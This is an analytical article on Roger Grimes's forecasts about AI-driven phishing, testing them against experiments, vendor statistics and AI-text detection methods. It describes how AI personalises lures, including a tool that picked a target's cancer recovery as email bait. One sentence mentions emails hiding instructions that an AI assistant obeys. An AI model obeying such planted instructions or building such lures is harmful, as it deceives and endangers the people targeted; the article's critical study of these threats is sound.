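# Roger A. Grimes's columns on AI-powered phishing and social engineering

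## What Grimes has written and forecast

Social engineering is tricking people into actions that harm them or their organisation, such as revealing a password or paying a false invoice. Phishing is social engineering by message, usually email, from a sender who pretends to be someone else. Spear phishing targets a particular person or group, using facts the sender has learned about them. For many years security trainers taught people to recognise phishing by its spelling mistakes, bad grammar and odd phrasing, which were common because many senders wrote in a language they knew poorly. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently in most major languages. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the security industry began to warn that phishers would use it.

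Roger A. Grimes was among those who gave that warning, and he has since turned it into forecasts with dates. He worked for the security companies Foundstone and McAfee and for Microsoft, according to his speaker's biography, RSA Conference's *Roger Grimes*, and he has written 16 books on computer security. From 2005 to 2019 he wrote a weekly security column for the trade magazines InfoWorld and CSO, as his World Economic Forum profile, *Roger A. Grimes*, also records. The column ended three years before ChatGPT was released, and CSO Online appears to have published nothing by him since the release. His columns on AI and phishing are posts on the blog of his employer, KnowBe4, and he has repeated and sometimes sharpened their claims in interviews and webinars. In the spring of 2026 he told theCUBE (2026), a technology video channel, that he had been with KnowBe4 "going on eight years". He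 is the company's CISO adviser, so he advises chief information security officers, the executives who buy what KnowBe4 sells.

KnowBe4 sells security training, email filtering and simulated phishing, in which an employer sends harmless fake phishing emails to its own staff and gives extra lessons to those who click. The company says it has more than 70,000 customer organisations. It benefits when they fear phishing and, because it sells AI defence tools, when they conclude that only AI can stop AI-powered attacks. Grimes's posts usually include both a warning and a KnowBe4 product, so each claim should be checked against outside evidence. The claims may still be right, and the original versions of several were more cautious than would have been best for sales.

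### 2023 and 2024: a problem of unknown size

In *Win The AI Wars To Enhance Security And Decrease Cyber Risk*, published in April 2023, Grimes (2023) expected criminal tools modelled on ChatGPT to make phishing more common and more sophisticated. He gave no number or date for this forecast. Most of the post describes KnowBe4 software, including a feature that picks simulated phishing emails to suit each employee's past performance and another that sorts the suspicious messages employees report.

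Grimes (January 2024) wrote in *AI Does Not Scare Me* that the days of misspelled, weirdly constructed phishing messages were "likely coming to an end", since anyone could now produce a convincing lure in a language they did not speak. Everyone in his field had expected this, and he was more worried about how phishers would use AI to answer their victims' questions. Many people who receive a phishing email write back before they act on it. Someone asked to pay an invoice might ask why the vendor is not on the approved list, and someone asked to send payments to a new account might ask what happened to the old bank. A phisher with weak English and no knowledge of the trade answers such questions badly, but with a chatbot can produce a fluent answer within seconds, in the jargon of the victim's industry. Grimes's example of such jargon is "census", which hotels and hospitals use for the number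 of occupied rooms or beds.

Grimes argues that better replies, as well as better first emails, raise what he calls the conversion rate, the share of potential victims who become actual ones. Anyone who studies only the first email will miss the effect of the replies. He reported that audiences made appreciative noises at an AI-written phishing email but went silent when they watched AI keep up the correspondence.

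Grimes did not claim to know how far the rate would rise. Two months later, in *How Much Will AI Help Cybercriminals?*, Grimes (2024) answered the title's question with "No one knows", and added that anyone who offered a figure was guessing or making it up. He wrote that AI might make cyberattacks a few per cent worse or hundreds of times worse, and that it would make every type of attack easier to perform. But most phishers' tools did not yet use AI, he wrote, and a person who fell for social engineering in 2024 had very, very likely been fooled by an attack that used no AI tools.

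Grimes then did offer a figure, from an agency that sends political mailings. The agency had found that AI-written emails raised donations by 3 to 4 per cent over emails written by people, and he suggested treating this as the minimum by which phishing could worsen if defenders did nothing. This is weak evidence, because he had heard the figure on television and had no document to link to, and because giving money to a candidate one already favours is not much like paying a stranger's invoice. One campaign's result also does not set a minimum for other uses. Grimes had a second figure of about the same size, but it concerns choosing among ready-made emails rather than writing them. When KnowBe4's AI chose which simulated phishing emails to send, more employees clicked than when human administrators chose, by a single-digit margin.

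### The reversal of 2025

Through these years Grimes ended his talks by reassuring audiences that, although AI attacks were coming, the attack likely to hit them would be one of the old ones, which were working just fine. Grimes (2026) recalls in *New Book! How AI and Quantum Impact Cyber Threats and Defenses* that the line always got a laugh and a sigh of relief. He says he changed his mind between March and July 2025, and the posts from those months support this.

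In March 2025, in *Autonomous Agentic AI-Enabled Deepfake Social Engineering Malware is Coming Your Way!*, Grimes (2025) observed that malware had changed surprisingly little since he took it apart for John McAfee in the late 1980s. He forecast a new kind that uses agentic AI, which is software that pursues a goal through a series of actions, with some freedom to choose them. He compares it to building a house, where the owner hires a general contractor who directs the plumbers, roofers and electricians. In agentic AI, a program called the orchestrator directs the other programs. In May, in *Agentic AI Ransomware Is On Its Way*, Grimes (2025) expected such software to carry out extortion attacks "this year or by 2026". The same month, in an interview published as SiliconANGLE's *As agentic AI drives new malware risks, KnowBe4 points to smart defenses* (2025), he predicted that hacking would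 become heavily agentic in "a year or two". He also told the interviewers that 70 to 90 per cent of social engineering attacks now seemed to show some sign of AI. He named no source, and he has long given the same range for a different quantity, the share of successful attacks that involve social engineering. SiliconANGLE disclosed that KnowBe4 sponsored the segment but had no editorial control.

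Grimes (2025) dropped his old closing line in *AI Attacks Are Coming in a Big Way Now!*, published on 10 July. He told readers that "this year is different" because a successful attack on them in 2025 was likely to involve AI, and that by the following year AI would "for sure" be the main way they were attacked. He described phishing in which the attacker names a company and software then finds its employees, collects their addresses, phone numbers, hobbies and current projects, and writes each of them the message it rates most likely to succeed. Skilled attackers had always done such research by hand, and Grimes cited a Barracuda Networks figure, discussed in the next section, on how much of the damage from email comes from the few messages based on it.

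Most phishers would not need to build AI features themselves. They use phishing kits, which are ready-made criminal software or rented services that write, send and manage the messages, and the kits' developers can add AI for them. Grimes expected use of AI in phishing to be "close to 100%" by the end of 2025. It is not quite clear whether he meant emails or tools. He had just given two figures of about 82 per cent, one for phishing emails written with AI and the other for phishing tools whose sellers advertise AI, and he then said that tools without AI would lose their customers. The forecast is easier to meet if it is about tools, since a kit may offer an AI feature that its users ignore.

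In *The Rapid Advancement of Malicious AI Is Changing Cyberdefense Forevermore*, published on 5 November, Grimes (2025) gave the best-known version of his forecast: "by the end of 2026, most hacking attacks will be driven by AI."

In July, Grimes was writing about the present and counted any role for AI, however small, in a successful attack on the reader. His November forecast was about most hacking of every kind, 14 months later, and about attacks "driven by" AI. If that phrase means only that AI played some part, he was forecasting for the end of 2026 roughly what he had described in July as already under way. If it means that AI conducts the attack, the November forecast is much bolder than the July statement. Grimes did not make clear which he meant, though later in the same post he restated his forecast as most hacking being "AI-enabled", a weaker term.

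### His reasons

In the November post, Grimes gives his fullest account of what changed his mind. Chatbots removed the language mistakes that gave phishing away, so KnowBe4 no longer teaches spelling and grammar errors as the primary sign of it. Image generators then produced fake photographs, and voice cloning produced fake voicemail from a few seconds of recorded speech. Fake video with sound followed in early 2024, but criminals had to record it beforehand. In a $25 million theft that Grimes describes, everyone on a video call except the victim was fake. When the victim asked a question, the criminals had no clip that answered it, so they ended the call, blamed the internet connection and finished the fraud by message.

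Early in 2025, Grimes and his colleagues came across a Chinese website that let users take on a celebrity's face live, but not the voice. Software that also changed the voice soon followed. The last step, which Grimes considered decisive, was to put a chatbot behind the face and voice. A person writes the instructions, and the chatbot chooses what to ask and how to respond. His colleague Perry Carpenter demonstrated this at KnowBe4's conference in April 2025 with a synthetic Taylor Swift who posed as a technical support worker and coaxed personal information out of a pretend victim. Grimes added that AI had begun to beat human social engineers in contests.

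All of this is evidence that an attack is possible. To estimate when it will be in general use, Grimes relies on a rule of thumb. He wrote in July that when researchers find a way to misuse AI, it takes about 6 to 12 months to reach mainstream malware and phishing tools, and within a year nearly every related tool has it. A KnowBe4 press release about ransomware quoted him as saying that bad actors trail good ones by 6 to 12 months. His November forecast that most hacking would use AI in 2026 follows from this rule, since AI overtook human social engineers at the start of 2025 and criminals need about a year to build the advance into their tools.

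Grimes gives no list of past cases to check the rule against, and one case in his own posts fits it badly. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and security people immediately saw that it could be used for phishing. The rule implies that nearly every phishing tool should have had a language model by the end of 2023. Yet Grimes wrote in March 2024, some 16 months after the release, that the tools most phishers used still had no AI. The rule may hold for when criminals first use a technique, but it is less reliable for predicting when most of them will have adopted it, which is the date that matters for a forecast about "most hacking".

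The November post also cites actual crimes. In August 2025 the security company ESET reported ransomware that used AI, and Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, reported a criminal who had used AI against 17 companies. Grimes called these the first instances of a coming flood. Both reports came out after the July post, so they cannot have caused his change of mind, but they gave him examples other than demonstrations to cite.

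### The forecasts in 2026

In February 2026 Grimes used stronger language, predicting that most malicious hacking would move that year "from human hands to AI bots", with attackers "phasing out human involvement". A month later, Grimes (2026), in *[Arms Race] Hackers Use AI. Here’s Why Defenders Must Too*, returned to milder wording, calling 2026 the year hacking became "mostly an AI-enabled endeavor". There he called himself an "AI realist", someone who does not believe that AI will kill everybody or take every job, and who asks what a product can do rather than whether it contains AI.

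The March post adds an economic argument. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, had found that scams that used AI took 4.5 times as much value as scams that didn't. Grimes told theCUBE that an attacker would have to be dumb not to switch to AI, and so every attacker would switch that year. The incentive is plausible, but the comparison does not show that AI caused the difference, because large, well-organised gangs may both steal more and buy new tools sooner.

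He also wrote that malware that tries out two versions of a scam message and switches to the better one without asking its owner was still to come. A week later, in *So Many AI Attacks, It Made Quantum Seem Easy*, Grimes (2026) noted that most news of new attacks involving AI was about attacks against AI systems, such as emails with hidden instructions that an AI assistant obeys, and not about attacks by AI. This does not refute his forecast for the year, because news coverage follows novelty more than frequency, but the flood he forecast was not yet visible in the reports he was reading in mid-March.

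Grimes's hope for defenders has hardly changed since 2023. He argues that "good actors" invented AI and use it more than criminals do. In January 2024 he hoped that defenders' AI would offset attackers' AI, so that the overall damage would not be much worse. By July 2025 he saw real hope, for the first time in his career, that the future would be safer than the present. This part of his argument is the closest to KnowBe4's business, and his evidence for it comes mainly from the company, such as early data that its AI lowers risk three times as much as a human administrator who runs the same training. He is also not always so moderate. In his March 2026 post, he tells readers that they will lose with non-AI tools alone, then concedes a few paragraphs later that one does not strictly need AI to defeat AI.

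If defenders' AI works as Grimes hopes, criminals could use AI in nearly every attack while losses stay flat. Loss figures alone therefore cannot confirm or refute his forecasts about how attackers work.

Grimes appears not to have publicly revisited those forecasts in the second half of 2026. The newest post in his KnowBe4 author listing, *Roger Grimes*, is dated 11 June. *I Love Device-Bound Session Credentials, But They Are Still Phishable and Hackable* (Grimes, 2026) discusses a Google defence against browser cookie theft.

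### What can be tested

Six of his claims are definite enough to compare with evidence:

- Language tells vanish from phishing (January 2024, no date given).
- Spear phishing becomes a mass activity, because AI researches each target and writes to each one (July 2025, repeated in 2026).
- Attackers need less skill, in languages above all but also in the making of fake audio and video (2024 and 2025).
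- Nearly all phishing, or nearly all phishing tools, use AI by the end of 2025 (July 2025).
- AI drives most hacking by the end of 2026 (November 2025).
- Autonomous attacks become normal during 2026 (February 2026, with earlier versions from 2025).

The same evidence could make the fifth claim true or false, depending on what "driven by AI" means. In an AI-assisted attack, people run the operation and AI does some of the work, as when a phisher has a chatbot correct an email and then sends it through an ordinary kit. In an autonomous attack, a person sets the goal and AI chooses and carries out most of the steps. In July 2025, Grimes gave the example of a hacker who tells the software to break into companies of a certain kind and size and steal their payroll money, and does nothing more.

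Grimes uses both meanings, at times within seconds of each other. In Truth in IT's *KnowBe4* (2026), a webinar posted in April 2026 and perhaps recorded some months earlier, he predicted that by the end of the year most hacking would be "automated AI agents", and then that most social engineering would be "AI enabled". If the forecast means AI-assisted attacks, it requires only that criminals widely use common writing tools, and a survey of phishing emails or kits could largely confirm it. If it means autonomous attacks, confirming it requires evidence from inside the attacks of who or what picked the targets and decided each next step, and an email that reached its victim's inbox seldom contains such evidence.

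## Experiments on AI-written and personalised phishing

Grimes argues that spear phishing is rare but does most of the harm, and that if AI makes researching targets almost free, any phisher can send it in bulk. In his July 2025 post, he supports this with a single statistic from the email security company Barracuda Networks: spear phishing accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of email attacks but 66 per cent of successful compromises.

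### The Barracuda figure

Taken at face value, and if all the breaches came by email, spear phishing caused 66 per cent of breaches with 0.1 per cent of the messages, while everything else caused 34 per cent with 99.9 per cent. Dividing (66/0.1) by (34/99.9) gives about 1,900, so a spear-phishing message was about 1,900 times as likely to cause a breach as any other phishing message.

That ratio does not directly apply to messages that AI personalises in bulk, because attacks researched by hand rely on more than personal details. The attacker has probably picked someone who can pay invoices or reset passwords, and may write from a colleague's hijacked account and keep up the correspondence for weeks. Software that adds a job title and a hobby to a million emails reproduces only the personal details, and most recipients control nothing worth stealing.

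The 66 per cent comes from a survey of 1,350 IT and security managers, not a count of breaches. Barracuda's *2023 spear-phishing trends* (2023) combines the survey with the company's own scans of email. Three-quarters of the managers said their organisation had suffered a successful email attack in the past year, and half said it had fallen victim to spear phishing. Barracuda divided 50 by 75 and concluded that two out of three successful email attacks were spear phishing. But the division gives the share of affected organisations that had at least one spear-phishing incident. If each of those organisations had one such incident and nine ordinary ones, and each of the other victims had ten ordinary ones, the managers would have given the same answers, but spear phishing would account for about 7 per cent of incidents.

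The 0.1 per cent figure has a different fault. Barracuda found nearly 30 million spear-phishing emails among 50 billion emails, including legitimate ones, which is 0.06 per cent. Later in its report, Barracuda describes this as a share of email attacks, and Grimes repeats that description. Barracuda puts spam, malware and other high-volume attacks at about 16 per cent of email, so spear phishing was closer to 0.4 per cent of attacks. That correction lowers the ratio from 1,900 to about 500, even if the 66 per cent were right. Barracuda also defines spear phishing broadly. Scams such as fake lottery winnings and unclaimed packages make up 47 per cent of the category, and messages that imitate well-known companies make up another 42 per cent.

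On 31 May 2023, KnowBe4 published *Spear Phishing Trends in 2023* (Sjouwerman, 2023), which quotes the passage in which Barracuda derives the 66 per cent by division. KnowBe4 then overlooked this derivation. Soon afterwards it multiplied the 66 per cent by its estimate that social engineering plays a part in 70 to 90 per cent of breaches, and told readers that dealing with spear phishing would cut their risk by 46 to 59 per cent. In July, *How KnowBe4 Can Help You Fight Spear Phishing* (Grimes and Just, 2023) applied the 66 per cent to all cyberattacks, although Barracuda had derived it from answers about email.

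### What personal details add

Experiments give a better estimate because researchers can send different emails to similar people and count the clicks. Researchers can also measure what each email costs. Experiments cannot show how often criminals send such emails, and they seldom test whether an email would get past a company's filters or whether a click would lead to a theft.

Fred Heiding of Harvard and his colleagues ran two early experiments that security writers still quote. In the first, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 112 people received emails written by GPT-4, by human experts who followed a set of psychological rules, or by GPT-4 with the experts' help. A control group received ordinary phishing, and 19 to 28 per cent clicked. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024) gives average rates of 37 per cent for GPT-4,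 74 per cent for the experts and 62 per cent for the two together. These emails addressed a group rather than individuals, for example by offering Harvard students a Starbucks gift card. The article also states that 60 per cent of participants fell for "AI-automated" phishing, about as many as for the experts' emails. That appears to be the rate for emails the experts had edited, since GPT-4 alone did only half as well as the experts.

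The second experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), automated the research as well as the writing. Software collected public information about each of 101 recruited participants, then wrote and sent the email. The AI's emails and the human experts' emails each drew clicks from 54 per cent of recipients, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. But the four groups had only about 25 people each, so both 54 per cent figures have a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points, and the true rates could differ widely. A journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), has the same number of participants and the same four groups, so its date does not mean that it tested 2026 models.

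*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger test on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. (Its introduction, too, repeats Barracuda's 66 per cent.) Searches on the employees' email addresses found public information about 4,010 of them. Small, freely available AI models used this information to write emails to most of these people, typically about a conference, a seminar or a collaboration. A senior security researcher wrote to another 100, spending up to five minutes reading about each person and up to two minutes writing. Everyone else received a generic email, either a password-reset message written by a person or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

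| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |

The AI-personalised rate is 10.0 per cent in the paper because the total includes emails that never arrived. With or without those emails, AI personalisation multiplied clicks by between two and three, far less than 1,900.

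Even that overstates the effect somewhat, because only people with a public presence could receive a personalised email, and they were also more likely to click on generic ones. As a check, about 600 of them received generic emails. About 7 per cent clicked on the AI's survey invitation and about 5 per cent on the password reset, compared with 3 to 4 per cent of the people the search had found nothing about. Among comparable people, personalisation therefore raised clicks by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

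When the AI had little or a moderate amount of information about recipients, about 12 per cent of them clicked. Among the third of people with the fullest profiles, the rate was 6.3 per cent, hardly above the rate for generic emails. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles and drifted off the subject, which made the emails vaguer. People with a large public presence may also be more careful with email.

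The click rates were probably lower because the university had warned its staff a week before the experiment to expect phishing, and because the researchers used weaker models than the commercial ones. The university also set its spam filter to let the emails through, but this may not have raised the rates much, since the filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails that the researchers did expose to it. They add that filters can catch a campaign once it reuses sender names or other details, as a criminal's mass mailing might.

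The experiment strongly supports Grimes on cost. The AI produced 4,010 personalised emails for about $120, or 3 cents each, which is around 30 cents per click. The human writer got more than twice the click rate but spent about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. A phisher who sends 100 emails would pay $3 for personalisation and gain perhaps four or five clicks over a generic message. At that price even a small advantage is worth buying, so Grimes's argument does not depend on a ratio in the thousands. But the extra damage would be much smaller than the Barracuda figure suggests.

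Two smaller studies help to explain which details persuade people. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers for their job, their duties, a colleague's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote each worker eight phishing emails at four levels of detail. Each added level raised by 28 per cent the odds that a worker would choose to open the link, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. Workers said that wrong or vague details, or requests through an odd channel, made them suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake and had supplied accurate facts themselves, whereas an attacker who relies on a web search will get some facts wrong.

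Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, used AI to write emails based on 200 public Instagram profiles. They found that 10 to 15 posts gave the AI enough material, and that a typical email contained only one or two true facts about the person alongside invented details. They sent nothing to the people in the profiles. Instead, 70 other people rated screenshots of the emails on a five-point scale of suspiciousness. The AI's emails scored 2.75, against 4.44 for real phishing, and were rated slightly less suspicious than harmless emails from the defunct energy company Enron. The raters could judge whether an email to a stranger looked plausible, but not whether it would have fooled the person it described, who might know that a named friend or event did not exist.

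### AI against professional phishers

Grimes claims that AI now beats human social engineers. In *If You Think Social Engineering Is Bad, It’s Going To Get Worse*, published in August 2025, he wrote that AI had outperformed the human by 24 per cent in one contest (Grimes, 2025). A more specific claim credited to him is that AI chatbots are "24.8% more likely" than humans to obtain personal information. Both figures probably come from Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025), although that report gives the margin as 23.3, 23.8 or 24 per cent in different places and never as 24.8.

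Hoxhunt, like KnowBe4, sells phishing training. It compared simulated phishing emails written by AI with those written by its red team, professionals who attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences. In 2023, both sides wrote emails from the same prompt, and people clicked on 4.2 per cent of the human emails and 2.9 per cent of ChatGPT's. For the next two rounds, Hoxhunt built an AI agent, gave it each recipient's role and country, and sent 70,000 of the agent's emails per round to its customers' employees. In November 2024, people clicked on 2.3 per cent of the human emails and 2.1 per cent of the agent's. By March 2025, the agent was ahead, at 2.78 per cent to 2.25, and it matched or beat the humans with both novice and experienced users.

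Hoxhunt's test measured clicks on links. Nobody in it talked to a chatbot or gave one personal information, so it does not support the claim about chatbots. The 24 per cent figure is a relative margin, and in absolute terms the AI got about one more click for every 190 emails. Some of the AI's emails were improved versions of attacks that people had written, and Hoxhunt does not report those separately from the ones the AI wrote from scratch.

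Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) points out that the AI's success rate was no higher in 2025 than in 2023, while the human red team's had fallen by nearly half. Hoxhunt warns against comparing 2023 with the later years because its method changed. But the last two rounds used the same AI agent, and its click rate rose by about a third between them while the human red team's barely changed. The AI therefore seems to have improved, though the rounds were only a few months apart and the figures come from a company that now sells the agent.

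In the same August post, Grimes reports that simulated phishing emails chosen by KnowBe4's AI had come to fool two to three times as many people as those chosen by human administrators, up from an early single-digit advantage. KnowBe4's software can draw on each employee's record in earlier tests, which an outside attacker normally lacks.

### Conversation

These click rates don't measure what worried Grimes most in 2024, which was that AI would answer victims' questions better than a human phisher could. He does cite live contests between people and AI, which AI began to win in 2025. By his account, people won in 2023 and, narrowly, in 2024. He gives no scores, and he heard only second-hand that one audience in 2024 gave the losing AI a standing ovation.

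Better evidence comes from a study of romance scams, in which a fraudster spends weeks building a relationship before asking for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, by Gilad Gressel and colleagues, compared an AI agent with human operators in week-long text conversations. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46 per cent complied with its request, against 18 per cent for the human operators. KnowBe4's *AI Chatbots Are More Effective at Building Trust Than Human Scammers* summarises a WIRED article on the study.

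This experiment supports Grimes more directly than the Hoxhunt figures do, because it compares a chatbot with humans over a sustained exchange. However, it covers only the stage at which the scammer wins trust, before the victim hands over savings. A chatbot may also be better suited to friendly chat than to the business correspondence Grimes had in mind, where an accountant can phone the supplier to check.

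King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that deliberately malicious chatbots got users to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information. This shows how much a chatbot's instructions matter, but the experiment did not compare chatbots with human social engineers.

### Time and skill

How much time AI saves depends heavily on the human effort it is compared with. IBM's *With generative AI, social engineering gets more dangerous—and harder to spot* says AI can write an effective phishing email in five minutes, while a human team needs about 16 hours, including deep research. Yet the researcher in the TU Braunschweig experiment spent seven minutes on each email and beat the AI easily. The AI's advantage in that experiment was that it could write thousands of emails without fatigue or wage costs.

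Numaan Huq and David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro timed a larger part of the job. *From LinkedIn to Tailored Attack in 30 Minutes* describes a tool that one researcher spent just over 24 hours building with an AI coding assistant. The tool could profile a company's leadership from their public posts and produce tailored emails and a matching website in under half an hour. *From Holiday Snap to Custom Scam in 30 Minutes* describes a second tool, which did the same from a person's public photographs. It took about three days to build and also ran in under 30 minutes, whereas an earlier exercise by hand had taken two researchers nearly a week. The tool inferred from one woman's photographs that she had recovered from breast cancer, and it ranked that as the best subject for an email to her.

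Huq and Sancho did not test any of these emails on victims, so the demonstrations show how quickly the emails can be produced but not how often they would deceive people. They also only indirectly support Grimes's claim that attackers now need less skill. The coding assistant did much of the programming, but both are senior threat researchers who knew which information to collect and what a useful profile looks like. Czybik and colleagues, who are also specialists, had to train their email-writing model further before it produced usable messages. A direct test would give the same AI tools to novices and experienced phishers and compare how many people each group deceived.

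## How much real phishing email is written with AI

In July 2025, Grimes forecast that AI use in phishing would come close to 100 per cent by the end of the year. He started from a figure of 82.6 per cent, which he credited to Egress, an email security company owned by KnowBe4, and presented as the share of phishing emails "crafted using AI-enabled tools". In other counts of malicious email from 2025, the share made with AI ranges from under 5 per cent to 56 per cent. Much of the disagreement is about what to count as AI use.

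### KnowBe4's figures

The 82.6 per cent figure comes from KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (March 2025), which covers phishing emails that the company's filtering product, Defend, detected between mid-September 2024 and mid-February 2025. KnowBe4 says the emails "utilized AI" or "exhibited some use of AI", which is looser than Grimes's "crafted". An email with human-written text might still count if AI had made an image or padded an attachment. KnowBe4 describes one such attachment, in which criminals used AI-generated filler to hide three lines of code that downloaded ransomware, and to slow virus scanners.

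KnowBe4 does not explain how it decided that an email had used AI. It found some use of AI in 90.9 per cent of what it calls polymorphic phishing emails, which are nearly identical but differ in small details, so a filter that has blocked one may not block the next. But most of its sample subject lines are ordinary phrases or brand names followed by random characters, which a simple script can add without AI. If KnowBe4 treated such variation as a sign of AI, its count includes many emails made without a language model.

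There is reason to be cautious about other numbers in the report too. KnowBe4 states that 76.4 per cent of phishing attacks in 2024 had a polymorphic feature, but its own chart shows no month above 74.3 per cent that year and an average of 57 per cent. It also states that the share of phishing emails using AI, 82.6 per cent, was up 53.5 per cent on the year before. If that is a relative increase, about 54 per cent of phishing emails already used AI in the winter of 2023–24, but Grimes wrote in March 2024 that most phishers' tools did not use it.

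KnowBe4's later figures are slightly higher. Its *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (April 2026) describes 85.8 per cent of phishing attacks in the previous six months as "AI driven". The Register's *Most phishing now uses AI, says KnowBe4* (2026) gives the figure as nearly 86 per cent of campaigns. Paubox's *86% of phishing campaigns now use AI as attacks expand beyond email* (2026) adds figures for the two previous years.

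| Period | What the figure covers | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Emails | 73.8% | KnowBe4, 2025 |
| September 2024 to February 2025 | Emails | 82.6% | KnowBe4, 2025 |
| 2024 | Campaigns | 80% | Paubox |
| 2025 | Campaigns | 84% | Paubox |
| Six months before the April 2026 report | "Attacks" | 85.8% | KnowBe4, 2026 |

The two figures for 2024 could both be right if one counts campaigns and the other counts emails. Suppose that eight of ten campaigns use AI and send 1,000 emails each, while the other two send 1,400 each. AI accounts for 80 per cent of the campaigns but 8,000 of the 10,800 emails, or 74 per cent. This works only if the campaigns without AI are larger, but KnowBe4 argues that AI lets criminals send on a greater scale. KnowBe4 may instead have changed how it recognises AI between the two reports. The unit is also uncertain, since KnowBe4's press release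 for the 2026 report refers to attacks rather than campaigns.

If Grimes meant emails, his forecast was too high, according to his employer's figures. The share was already above 80 per cent at the start of 2025 and barely rose during the year he expected it to approach 100. If he meant phishing tools, these figures do not test the forecast. KnowBe4's researchers found AI tools for sale on criminal markets at prices from $4.73 to $3,000, so a phisher can buy one cheaply, but the prices do not show how many phishing kits include AI.

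KnowBe4's wording changed more than its numbers did between the two reports. The earlier report used the phrase "some use of AI", while the later one used "AI driven", which is nearly the phrase Grimes uses in his forecast about most hacking by the end of 2026. The published counts don't show that AI was doing more of the work.

### How detectors recognise AI text

Phishing emails carry no record of whether AI wrote them, so every estimate is an inference. The security company LevelBlue describes two measures that many detectors use. Perplexity is how hard it is to predict each word from the words before it, and burstiness is how much the sentences vary in length and structure. Language models tend to choose likely words and write sentences that are similar in length and structure, so low scores on both measures suggest that AI wrote the text.

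A developer can also train a detector on examples. Mimecast, which sells email security, built one and tested it on 70,000 emails written by people and 17,000 texts written by language models. Analysts sometimes look at the code in a message instead of its prose. Sublime Security reports that Microsoft examined a phishing campaign from August 2025 whose image files hid malicious code. The functions in that code had long descriptive names ending in random characters, which Microsoft considered typical of code written by a language model.

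Each method can label human writing as AI-written. People who write careful, formal business English produce predictable sentences, as AI does, and LevelBlue warns that detectors give false positives. Honest writers also use AI, and when Mimecast applied its detector to email in general, it found that AI-written messages were becoming more common. Phishers often copy real notifications from banks and software companies, so if a company wrote the original with a chatbot, a detector will count the phisher's copy as AI-written phishing.

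False positives inflate the measured share of AI-written phishing most when AI use is rare. Suppose that AI wrote 100 of 1,000 phishing emails, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of those but also 10 per cent of the 900 that people wrote. It flags 90 emails correctly and 90 wrongly, so the measured share is 18 per cent when the true share is 10. Only an analyst who knows both the detection rate and the false-positive rate can correct for this, by subtracting the false-positive rate from the measured share and dividing by the difference between the two rates: (18 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 10 per cent.

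### The Columbia and Barracuda study

Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda to study hundreds of thousands of malicious and unsolicited emails from February 2022 to April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the researchers could count any of those that a detector flagged as AI-written as a false positive. They calibrated three detectors on these early emails and on AI-written emails they had generated, and based their estimate on the most precise of the three.

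According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), AI wrote 51 per cent of spam by April 2025, but only 14 per cent of business email compromise, a fraud in which the attacker poses by email as a manager, colleague or supplier to redirect money. AI's share of such fraud was also rising much more slowly than its share of spam.

Neither figure covers all phishing. Spam includes unwanted advertising, and business email compromise is only one type of phishing, though an expensive one. The researchers regard both figures as conservative, because a detector set to avoid false positives misses some AI text. Fraudulent payment requests can also be very short, which gives a detector little text to analyze. But the figures could also be too high, because the calibration assumes that people who write phishing without a chatbot still write as they did in 2022. If more of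 them now use translation software or grammar checkers, the detector may mistake their emails for AI text.

Even so, false positives alone can hardly explain the gap between these numbers and KnowBe4's 82.6 per cent. Suppose AI wrote half of all phishing emails, about the level the study found in spam, and a detector recognised 90 per cent of them. To reach 82.6 per cent, the detector would also have to wrongly flag three-quarters of the emails that people wrote. KnowBe4 more likely counted many uses of AI other than writing the text.

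The study also found that the emails the detector flagged were more formal than the rest, had fewer grammatical errors and used more sophisticated language, but were no more urgent in tone. Some were reworded versions of the same message, which suggested to Barracuda that attackers were testing which wording got past filters and drew more clicks. Columbia Engineering quotes the lead author's conclusion that attackers mainly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors and have not changed their strategies.

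This fits Grimes's account of 2023 and 2024, in which phishers use chatbots to make up for their poor English. It offers less support for his account of 2025, in which AI plans the approach to each victim, although such planning would not always show in an email's text. The finding about grammar is also partly circular, since a detector based on smooth, even prose will tend to flag emails with few mistakes.

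### Phishing that gets past the filters

*Phishing Trends Report (Updated for 2026)* (Baker and Cartier, 2026) draws on suspicious emails that employees of Hoxhunt's customers reported from their inboxes, so its sample leaves out everything the filters stopped. Hoxhunt's analysts found signs of AI in under 5 per cent of the phishing emails in each of the first 11 months of 2025. The share rose from 4 per cent in November to 56 per cent in December, then fell to 40 per cent in January 2026.

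The analysts looked for signs of AI in the email and on the web page it linked to. Typical signs were polished grammar, emojis beside the main instruction, buttons with rounded corners, and coloured boxes with a thick left border. The underlying code often contained labels such as "Main Content", which language models commonly add when they write web pages. This method misses phishers who used AI only to research victims or who deleted the labels. It can also count a page that an honest designer made with AI and a criminal then copied.

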